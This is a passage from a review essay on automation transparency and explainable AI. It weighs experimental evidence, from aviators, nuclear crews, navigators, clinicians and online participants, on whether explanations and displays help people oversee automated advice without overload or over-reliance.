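A display can reduce mental effort as well as add to it. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants rated their workload lower with the fuller screen than with the simpler one, and made correct decisions faster. The fuller screen probably spared them some arithmetic by showing scores they would otherwise have had to work out from the map. But choosing a vehicle was their only task. Miller's objection concerns people who are already busy, for whom a display is one more thing to watch. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* cites earlier experiments in which a fuller display did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they had a second task or very little time.

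Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, covers six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, each rated from 0 to 100. Only two of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency raised workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display as it showed more, which suggests they had more to process. In the other, participants supervised a simple robot, and the increase came mainly from their ratings of physical demand. The experimenters thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. The remaining experiments that measured workload found no change or a decrease.

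These results are reassuring, but some of the experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest increase in workload. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, looked at the experiments based on the SAT model and found the workload results mostly weak and not statistically significant. Tests on trained people doing demanding work are more informative.

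### Army aviators with four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed a button whenever one of four lights came on, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. An automated system could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80%, or 85% on the circle task, which was similar to a novice's score or slightly better.

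The system used an estimate of the aviator's workload to determine when to help. It based the estimate on a model of how much the current tasks interfered with one another, not on the aviator's heart rate or eyes. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system selected a task to give back. With voluntary handover, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the system moved the task itself and the aviator could not overrule it.

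The opaque display had only these switches. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of the estimated workload and lines marking the two limits, which helped explain why a task was about to pass between the aviator and the automation. The panel also let the aviator adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions, but it was not designed to show whether the automation was doing the task well.

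Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handover. The researchers used Endsley's SAGAT method, freezing the simulation at intervals to ask the aviators about the situation. Aviators rated their workload every 30 seconds and again after each session, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and heart activity.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload and that the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays with voluntary handover by default, and keep transparency for training, quieter periods or when the crew requests it. The averages in their own report support only part of what they concluded, so the study is weaker support for the overload objection than their conclusions suggest. The table shows the most relevant averages. The researchers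 had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, and the table restores the original sign.

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
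| Watching the lights (higher is better) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators' own ratings of workload hardly differed between displays. Of the ten separate measures of workload, only multitasking efficiency and watching the lights differed significantly, and both were better with the transparent display. The improvement in watching the lights was tiny. If it came entirely from speed, it would mean responding about a tenth of a second sooner, by the scoring formula in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024). Projection was much better with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 against 0.29. The researchers reported better comprehension with the opaque display, but the difference appeared mainly when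 handover was forced.

The workload claim rests on a statistical test that combined the ten measures. Such a test can show that two displays differ, but only the individual measures show in which direction, and the researchers seem to have misread the direction. A misprint in their table could also explain the contradiction, but that is less likely because another of their analyses agrees with the table. That analysis looked for the combination of measures that best separated the two displays. Opaque sessions scored higher on this combination, and projection counted negatively toward it, which is consistent with projection being worse with the opaque display. Unless the researchers show that the printed averages are wrong, their study is poor evidence that the panel overloaded anyone.

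The awareness results also depend on the choice of questions. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which has little to do with overseeing automation. One comprehension question was which tasks the system had automated during the previous round. An aviator who had flipped the switch would presumably remember this better than one who had not, which may partly explain why comprehension was so much higher with voluntary handover (0.84 against 0.64).

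Voluntary handover also improved trust more than the transparent display did, judging by the aviators' behavior rather than their trust ratings, which barely changed. The clearest difference was in how much they watched the fuel task while the automation was running it. They spent 12% to 14% of their viewing time on it with voluntary handover, compared with 18% with forced handover and the opaque display, and 33% with forced handover and the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since the automation was only about as good as a novice and the researchers did not measure whether aviators noticed its mistakes.

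The researchers also acknowledge that the sample was small, that the sessions were too short to show how trust develops, and that a desktop simulator has none of the motion or danger of flight. They compared only two amounts of information. A panel that showed what the automation was getting wrong might have had quite different effects from a graph of the pilot's own workload.

### Nuclear crews and an agent that ran the plant

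*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides better evidence that a display can get in the way. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In two of them, automation such as controllers that regulate equipment and interlocks that block unsafe actions controlled individual parts of the plant, but the crews still ran the plant themselves.

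The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component on the plant displays. It also had separate displays for examining controllers and programs in detail, and it presented the automation's activities in words and pictures. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues' summary, crews using it responded faster to disturbances, detected more departures from normal operation and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also found the work less complex.

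Situation awareness improved in only one of the two experiments, when spoken messages told crews what equipment had failed and why. Messages that covered only what had failed did not produce the same improvement. A short explanation was therefore useful during the work, at least to experts who already knew the plant well.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out whole procedures to start up the plant from cold. The crew monitored the agent and stepped in when something interrupted it. The transparent version added two screens showing which part of the sequence the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without these screens, the crew had to infer what the agent was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures.

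This display is close to the one that Endsley and the National Academies committee recommend, but crews with the extra screens had no better situation awareness and achieved no more of their goals. They also detected fewer departures from normal operation and checked the system's information less often, yet they did not rate their workload any higher. An experimenter who relied on workload ratings would have concluded that the screens were harmless. "Overload" may be the wrong word, since the crews seem to have been looking in the wrong place without feeling busier.

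Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two reasons. Monitoring the plant and the agent at once may have been more than the crews could manage, and the separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. An agent can carry out every step of a procedure correctly while a pump is failing, so a crew watching the steps closely may miss the failure. Separate screens are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two successful experiments also had some. The difference may be that those crews could also see the automation's activity next to the component it was controlling.

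The crews' role had also changed, from running the plant to mostly watching the agent run it. Messages about components no longer usually concerned something they were using or had to fix. Endsley's automation conundrum predicts that people in this role will be slower to notice trouble, and giving them more to watch does not restore their active part in the work. Van de Merwe and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 17 experiments. The benefits of transparency were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or could take over from it, and uncertain when they only monitored it.

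The agent's activity was also more complicated to display than a single controller's. All of these things changed together between the component experiments and the agent experiment, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should not assume that what works for component automation will work for agents.

In their 2020 report with Joe, they go further and argue that some automation is better hidden. Their example is electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car by itself and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no use for a display of how the system distributes the braking. They also argue that showing operators everything advanced automation does would almost certainly overload them. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hid MCAS because they wrongly assumed that pilots would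 never have to deal with it. Automation can safely stay hidden only if the designers are right that nobody will need to intervene.

### Ship navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

Another experiment tested professionals whose only task was to assess an agent's plan. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a vessel on its own to avoid other ships and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The researchers used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

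More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Heavy traffic generally made the task harder whatever the display showed, but transparency canceled out its effect on comprehension. Navigators with more information understood the system's reasoning well even in complex situations, when overseers most need to understand it.

However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do when the display included its reasoning. The researchers advise care in using such displays where time is critical. Two ships on open water may have many minutes before they meet, so a navigator can spend some of them reading, but the driver of a braking car has no time to read. The researchers' advice fits Chen and colleagues' view that a display can leave out the reasons when time is short.

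The experiment does not show what would happen on a busy bridge. The navigators' job was to interpret the display, so reading it did not distract them from other work. The nuclear crews also had a plant to watch, and in their case the extra screens seem to have done harm.

### Would a different arrangement help?

If the problem with the nuclear agent's screens was that they were separate from the plant's, designers could build the same information into the main display. Van de Merwe and colleagues recommend considering this carefully. For a ship, they suggest drawing boxes around the objects the system has detected, marking those that pose a collision risk and highlighting the best route. The navigator would then see the traffic and the system's analysis of it on the same display.

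The component experiments are encouraging because they put information next to the equipment it described. But none of the experiments above compared showing the same information there and on a separate screen. A useful test would have crews monitor the same agent with its current step shown either on a separate screen or in the main display, beside the valve or pump it was operating. If crews still missed departures from normal operation with the step in the main display, the problem would more likely be the monitoring role than the layout.

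Designers can also show less information at once, either by presenting it in steps or by waiting for people to ask for it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an earlier experiment that compared these two methods in a task with uncrewed vehicles. People who could ask for information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to view everything in a fixed order, and were about equally accurate. Letting people ask therefore seems better than a fixed sequence, but the experiment did not test a screen that showed everything from the start, so it cannot show that either method is better than an ordinary display.

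*Adaptable Automation Transparency* made that comparison in 2025, using the Recommender. Its hypothesis was that people who had asked for more information would read it more thoroughly. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In 100 missions, the computer set the transparency level to low or high in random order. In the other 50, participants chose the level themselves after a six-second preview of the mission, before they saw the advice.

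They chose the fuller screen on only 39% of those missions, even though the researchers had made the choice as easy as they could. The extra information appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. Most people usually did without it. Twelve never chose it, and four always did.

Participants were no more accurate overall when they could choose than when the level was fixed. They also rated their workload higher after the missions in which they chose, even though there were half as many of these missions. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to look took effort, in which case giving overseers the choice adds to the overload it is supposed to reduce.

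Participants mostly asked for the fuller screen when a mission looked difficult. On a ten-point scale, they rated the difficulty of the missions for which they chose it at 5.5, and the others at 3.9. They were not significantly more likely to choose it when a mistake would cost them more money. A mission can look difficult even when the AI's advice is right, and an overseer who asks for help only when the task seems hard will not ask when the AI makes a mistake in an easy-looking case.

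A second experiment, with 88 students, removed the preview and let participants open the fuller screen with a click at any point in a mission. They opened it on 43% of missions, and 21 participants never used it. Again, letting participants choose the level was no better than fixing it.

These two experiments are not a decisive test of letting people choose when to see the extra information, because the fuller screen did not improve overall accuracy even when it was always on. However, when the researchers pooled their experiments with this task, a permanently fuller screen made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. For someone with only this task to do, the sensible default is to leave the information on. We still don't know whether a pilot or control room operator would do better with a button to show it, because the students had nothing else competing for their attention.

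The system could also decide how much to show the overseer. Vogl and colleagues suggest that eye tracking could detect when a pilot is losing track of the situation, and the system could then change the display or delay a handover. They did not test this. A self-adjusting display would spare the pilot the effort of choosing how much to see, but it would also be another piece of automation to keep track of, and it might hide something just as the pilot starts looking for it.

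### When live information is worth the attention

The case for live information is strongest when it saves the overseer work. The Recommender's fuller screen did calculations, the nuclear component displays saved crews from guessing what a controller was doing, and the navigators' display laid out a plan they had been asked to judge. In each case people could use the information directly in their task. So far there is little evidence that live information overloads people doing this kind of work, although a person may understand the system better and still fail to reject its bad advice.

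The case is much weaker when the information describes an agent and the danger is elsewhere. The nuclear crews needed to notice trouble in the plant, and two screens about the agent did not help. Their workload ratings did not reveal this, so designers checking whether a display is safe to add should measure what people stop noticing as well as how busy they feel. They should also be wary of showing reasoning to people who have only seconds to act, because it slowed even experienced navigators who had nothing else to do.

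A driver using driver assistance is in much the same position as the crew that watched the agent. The car does most of the driving, and the driver has to notice its mistakes by looking at the road. An outline projected onto the windshield, over the supposed obstacle, would let the driver compare it with the road at a glance. The same outline on a screen beside the steering wheel would draw the driver's eyes away from the empty lane and the truck in the mirror.

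## Do explanations make people rely on AI when they should?

On average, explanations seem to help people use AI advice very little, even in tasks that leave time to read them. A doctor who sees a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis usually has that time, unlike a driver. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People with explained AI advice did clearly better than people with no help (an effect size of 0.52), but barely better than people who got AI advice without an explanation (0.09). An effect size of 0.09 means that a typical person with explanations would outscore about 54% of those who got only the advice, when 50% would mean no difference.

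Even 0.09 may be too high, because explanations seemed to help more in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each study. It rises when, for instance, researchers do not report how they assigned people to groups.

| Risk of bias in the study | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no clear difference between the effects of explanations that show which inputs mattered most, those that show similar cases, and those that show what would have to change for the AI to give another answer.

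Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suggest that explanations might help more when people also get feedback, meaning they learn the right answer after each case. They re-analyzed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others, which compared a person working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (an effect size of −0.31, from 148 results). With both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (0.30), but that estimate comes from only 24 results, and the range of plausible values includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback as part of the experiment, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways too.

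Haag measured accuracy, which combines the hit rate with the correct rejection rate. A small average effect could therefore mean that explanations do almost nothing, or that they make people accept more good advice and more bad advice, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

### How an explanation changes trust

Lee and See described three ways people come to trust automation. People can use what they know to judge how well it is likely to perform. They can go by resemblance, as when a patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because doctors have been trustworthy before. Or they can go by feeling, which Lee and See stressed because people rarely have the time or knowledge to analyze every case.

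Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a pale patch on the chest X-ray. One doctor examines the patch, sees that it is only the edge of the heart, and rejects the diagnosis. This doctor trusts the program less because they understand what it based the diagnosis on. A second doctor gives the program some of the trust they would give a radiologist, because it points to the film much as a radiologist would. A third finds the marked-up image more reassuring than a diagnosis alone.

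Only the doctor who examined the patch responded to what it showed. Resemblance and reassurance would have raised trust equally whether or not the patch showed pneumonia, so they lead people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create.

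Explanations raise trust only slightly. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether people trusted the AI more when it was right.

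### When people and AI are equally good

Many early experiments could not show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the AI was far better at the task than the participants. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. In such a task, explanations can raise the joint score just by making people agree with the AI more often, and the best policy would be to let the AI decide alone.

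Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate and each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants either classified 50 reviews (all of beers or all of books) as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those in law school admission tests. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

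Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that counted most toward the AI's answer. For the law school questions, it showed an argument of up to two sentences that the researchers adapted from a test preparation book or wrote themselves. Participants learned the right answer each time. Those who judged reviews earned a little for each right answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach just by following the AI.

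The human-AI pairs beat the AI, but no type of explanation significantly improved their accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explanations also made people less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out, leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. In an invented example, if explanations led people to accept another 2% of the right answers and another 10% of the wrong ones, they would get 0.84 more reviews right and 0.8 more wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found the same pattern, with people accepting more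 of the right advice and rejecting less of the wrong advice.

The book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the AI's reasons there raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot the AI's mistakes in these reviews unaided, and may have learned to discount its advice.

They also tried to fix the problem with an "adaptive" version that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well, but only when the AI's confidence was low. This applied to 25 of the 50 reviews of each kind, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. Participants agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve. The other 18 low-confidence recommendations were right, so disagreeing more often helped only if people could tell which seven were wrong. Replacing the AI's highlights with passages that a researcher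 had picked made no significant difference, so the problem was not only that the AI's explanations were crude.

The experiment also complicates Berger and colleagues' suggestion. Participants got feedback after every answer, yet adding explanations to the confidence score still did not help. Feedback may be necessary for people to learn when to believe an explanation, but it was not enough here.

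### Making people think before they see the advice

People may accept wrong advice because they never really read the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, seldom studying each recommendation, and that they can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

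In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI recommended a choice and was right in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing another one.

Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation at once. For others, the researchers added one of three obstacles designed to make them think first:

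- They had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer.
- They saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers only the meals on which the AI was wrong, and only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | Explained advice at once | Explained advice after an obstacle | No AI |
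|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Thinking first helped a good deal on meals where the AI's advice was wrong, but people still did far worse on them than participants who had no AI. They also seem to have done slightly worse on the other meals. The share of right ingredients over all meals hardly changed (56% without an obstacle and 57% with one). Since a quarter of the meals had wrong advice, participants with an obstacle must have chosen correctly on roughly 67% of the rest, instead of 72%. That trade is acceptable for an overseer whose job is to catch errors, but poor for someone who just wants good meals.

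The obstacles helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. With the obstacles, these participants got the complete answer right on 11% of the meals with wrong advice, compared with 2% when they saw the advice at once. For the other participants, the rise from 3% to about 6% could have been due to chance. People also found the interfaces with obstacles more complex, so in an organization that used them, the staff who benefit from the obstacles might still complain about them.

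Every participant with an AI also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations cause over-reliance. The explanations gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavor match for each substitute, but the AI's errors came from misreading the photo, so reading the explanations more carefully would not have revealed them. To catch an error, participants had to compare the photo with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized and notice what was missing.

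Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice is not always best. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje (2026) compared showing advice while people judged whether two faces matched with showing it separately, and concluded that the right choice depends on the setting.

### What happens with clinicians

Online workers have little at stake when they judge beer reviews. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, criticizes the field for rarely reproducing realistic decisions, with medicine as the main exception.

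In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A standard AI advised them on some cases and a deliberately biased one on others. The biased AI might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. The heat maps should have exposed the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease.

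| Advice | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased AI, and even that small gain could have been chance. Unlike the highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. But they failed to do what an overseer would most want, which is to protect decisions from a faulty AI, even though the doctors had clinical training, could see which areas influenced the AI, and were under no severe time pressure.

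Heat maps have a mixed record. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies of them and found that they often made no difference or did harm. They helped less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. This makes sense if heat maps mainly teach people how the AI works, since knowing which parts of an image the AI used does not tell a doctor what the patient has.

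Reviews of medical AI seem to disagree about explanations, probably because they make different comparisons. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured performance. Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But most of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help, so the improvement may include the benefit of the advice itself. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received AI advice with explanations, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the explanations. The choice of comparison can make a large difference. Haag's average is 0.52 against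 no help but 0.09 against unexplained advice.

### Maintenance and spaceflight

Results from technical work are just as uneven. In *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System*, Rajabiyazdi tested 24 people on a program that helps decide when equipment needs maintenance. She found no evidence that explaining the program's output improved how people relied on it or how well they did. With so few participants, she could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's average, so the experiment mainly rules out a large benefit.

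Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, found a clearer benefit. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. In one session Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, which is roughly when an overseer needs help most, but the fuller explanations reduced this drop in performance. However, the fuller version added both numbers and justifications, so the numbers alone might have been enough. The finding also may not apply when the AI presents a wrong diagnosis with confidence.

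A person's final answer also may not show how an explanation affected their understanding of the situation. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) used another spaceflight simulator to compare types of explanation, and measured situation awareness as well as performance, workload, trust and preference. Measuring all of these is useful because they do not always change together. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used Endsley's SAGAT method and found that explanations could improve situation awareness. In a second experiment, novices who worked alongside an AI benefited from this, but experts performed worse with explanations than without them. The experts apparently had little to learn from the extra information but still had to attend to it.

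### When checking is worth the effort

Attention has a price, and some researchers think this explains most of the disappointing results. In their view, people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. Checking pays when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > c

Suppose an AI plans delivery routes, 25% of its routes are wrong, and a wrong route delays the driver by 10 minutes. Unchecked routes then delay drivers by an average of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 minutes. A dispatcher who spends five minutes checking each route uses more time than the errors would, but a two-minute check is worthwhile.

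| Per 100 routes | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to wrong routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Five-minute check | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Two-minute check | 200 | 0 | 200 |

When checking an AI output takes five minutes, the dispatcher sensibly accepts every output without checking. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, the dispatcher sensibly checks every output instead. An explanation that only cuts it to four minutes doesn't change the dispatcher's behavior, however clear it is.

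The table is based on a check that catches every error. If the two-minute check caught only 70% of them, the dispatcher would still lose 75 minutes to wrong routes, or 275 minutes including the time spent checking, and would do better not to check. The explanation therefore has to make the check dependable as well as quick.

Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account with mazes. A simulated AI named the exit, and participants could accept its answer or solve the maze themselves. In some versions the screen also marked the AI's path. Checking whether a marked path runs into a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. The marked path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but did not change it in easy ones, where checking the path saved almost no time. Explanations that took more effort to follow reduced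 over-reliance less, and paying people more for right answers also reduced it. In a final experiment, the researchers measured the value of different explanations by adapting a method that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot help trusting a machine. They fit the finding by Loft and colleagues that people checked automated advice more often when a mistake would cost them more money. But they do not contradict Buçinca and colleagues, since people can rely on a general impression because studying each case takes too much effort.

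The rule also shows how one explanation can both reduce over-reliance, by making checking quicker, and increase it, by making checking seem unnecessary. If the dispatcher finds the explained routes so convincing that the chance of error seems to be 10% instead of 25%, the expected loss seems to be one minute, and even the two-minute check looks like a waste. Whether over-reliance rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

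Checking is even less worthwhile when the AI is very reliable. If only 5% of the routes are wrong, the average loss is half a minute, so a check longer than 30 seconds wastes more time than it saves on average. By this rule, it is reasonable to stop checking such an AI, which may partly explain why Gegoff and colleagues' participants caught fewer errors when the Recommender was 90% reliable. Longer checks are worthwhile when errors are more serious. With the same 5% chance of error, a two-minute check saves time on average if a mistake wastes more than 40 minutes.

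But the person who checks the AI's advice is often not the person who is harmed by a mistake. A doctor with a full waiting room may check a treatment recommendation less carefully than the patient would want, even if every explanation is excellent. The hospital can do more about this by changing the doctor's schedule than by changing its software.

### Explanations that allow a check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiment with Bansal, draw a stricter conclusion in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation helps a person working with an AI do better than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not let people verify it.

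In the experiments above, a marked path through a maze was enough to check the AI's answer, whatever method the AI used to find it. Highlighted words in a beer review were not enough, because the last sentence might reverse everything before it. Participants still had to read the whole review, which took only about 17 seconds, so an explanation could save them almost no effort. A heat map may accurately show that the AI looked at the lower left lung without showing whether the lung is diseased. In the law school questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so a plausible argument was no evidence that the answer was right.

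This account predicts fairly well which explanations fail, but it offers limited help to designers because few decisions that need an overseer have answers a person can verify at a glance. A link to the source page lets a lawyer check a quotation, but no link will settle whether a patient has pneumonia or a borrower will repay a loan. In such cases an explanation can at most make part of the answer easier to check. The list of recognized ingredients in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did this, but people still had to think of comparing it with the photo.

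### Evidence for and against several options

The computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Christopher Miller who proposed displaced transparency) thinks the problem starts with the recommendation, before any explanation. When a program recommends one answer and then defends it, the person is left to accept or reject it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI" instead, in which the person chooses which possibilities to consider and the program gives the evidence for and against each one, without necessarily recommending any.

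One way to build this uses the "weight of evidence," which compares how likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight = log [P(finding | hypothesis true) ÷ P(finding | hypothesis false)]

Suppose 60% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 20% of those without pneumonia. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, so fever counts in favor of pneumonia. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the hypothesis. The program might show a doctor the following, again with invented numbers:

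| Finding | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Swollen ankles | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The totals assume that the findings are independent, and the doctor also has to consider how common each disease is. A conventional program might have just recommended treatment for heart failure and highlighted the ankles. The table shows that the two diagnoses have almost equal totals and that the fever is still unexplained, so the doctor has a reason to order another test. A doctor who knows that the patient's ankles have been swollen for years because of an old injury can discount that row, and the remaining evidence then favors pneumonia.

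*Towards the New XAI* (2024), by Miller, Thao Le and others, tested a weight-of-evidence version of Miller's 2023 proposal. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than participants who got a recommendation with an explanation, but they under-relied on it slightly more. This is encouraging and fits Gegoff and colleagues' finding that people scrutinized a display more closely when it came without a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because showing evidence for both answers did not make their participants more accurate. But they kept the recommendation on the screen, so they did not test Miller's proposal.

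The proposal requires more work from people. They have to think of the right possibilities, and if nobody considers a blood clot in the lung, a program that only responds to hypotheses may never bring it up. They also have to weigh several sets of evidence instead of reading one answer. The rule about checking suggests they will do this only when the stakes justify it. Withholding a recommendation also leads to worse decisions when the AI is much better than the person. In the meal experiment, participants without an AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw explained advice immediately, even though a quarter of that advice was wrong.

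A hospital might therefore have the program give a recommendation for routine cases and a table of evidence for difficult ones. But if the program also decides which cases are difficult, it will class a patient as routine when it has confidently misjudged their illness.

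## Does it matter when the information comes?

Endsley wants overseers to get most of their information during the work, while Miller wants them to get much of it before or after. The clearest test would be to give people the same facts at different times and count how often they step in correctly. Driving experiments come closest to this, but many measured how people felt about the car, and people can like or trust a car more without overseeing it any better.

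### What the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, varied the message drivers heard roughly one second before their car braked. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometer simulated course. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

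Drivers who heard the reason rated the car more favorably, on a scale that included how intelligent, helpful and reliable it seemed. Those who heard both messages felt the most anxious, annoyed or frustrated, yet they steered best. They ran over the road edge 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 for drivers who heard only what the car was doing. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering.

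The evidence for the safety result is weak. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. Even if the messages had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent measures differed significantly (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The researchers also write that reasons improved driving, but the reason made no difference unless drivers also heard what the car was doing.

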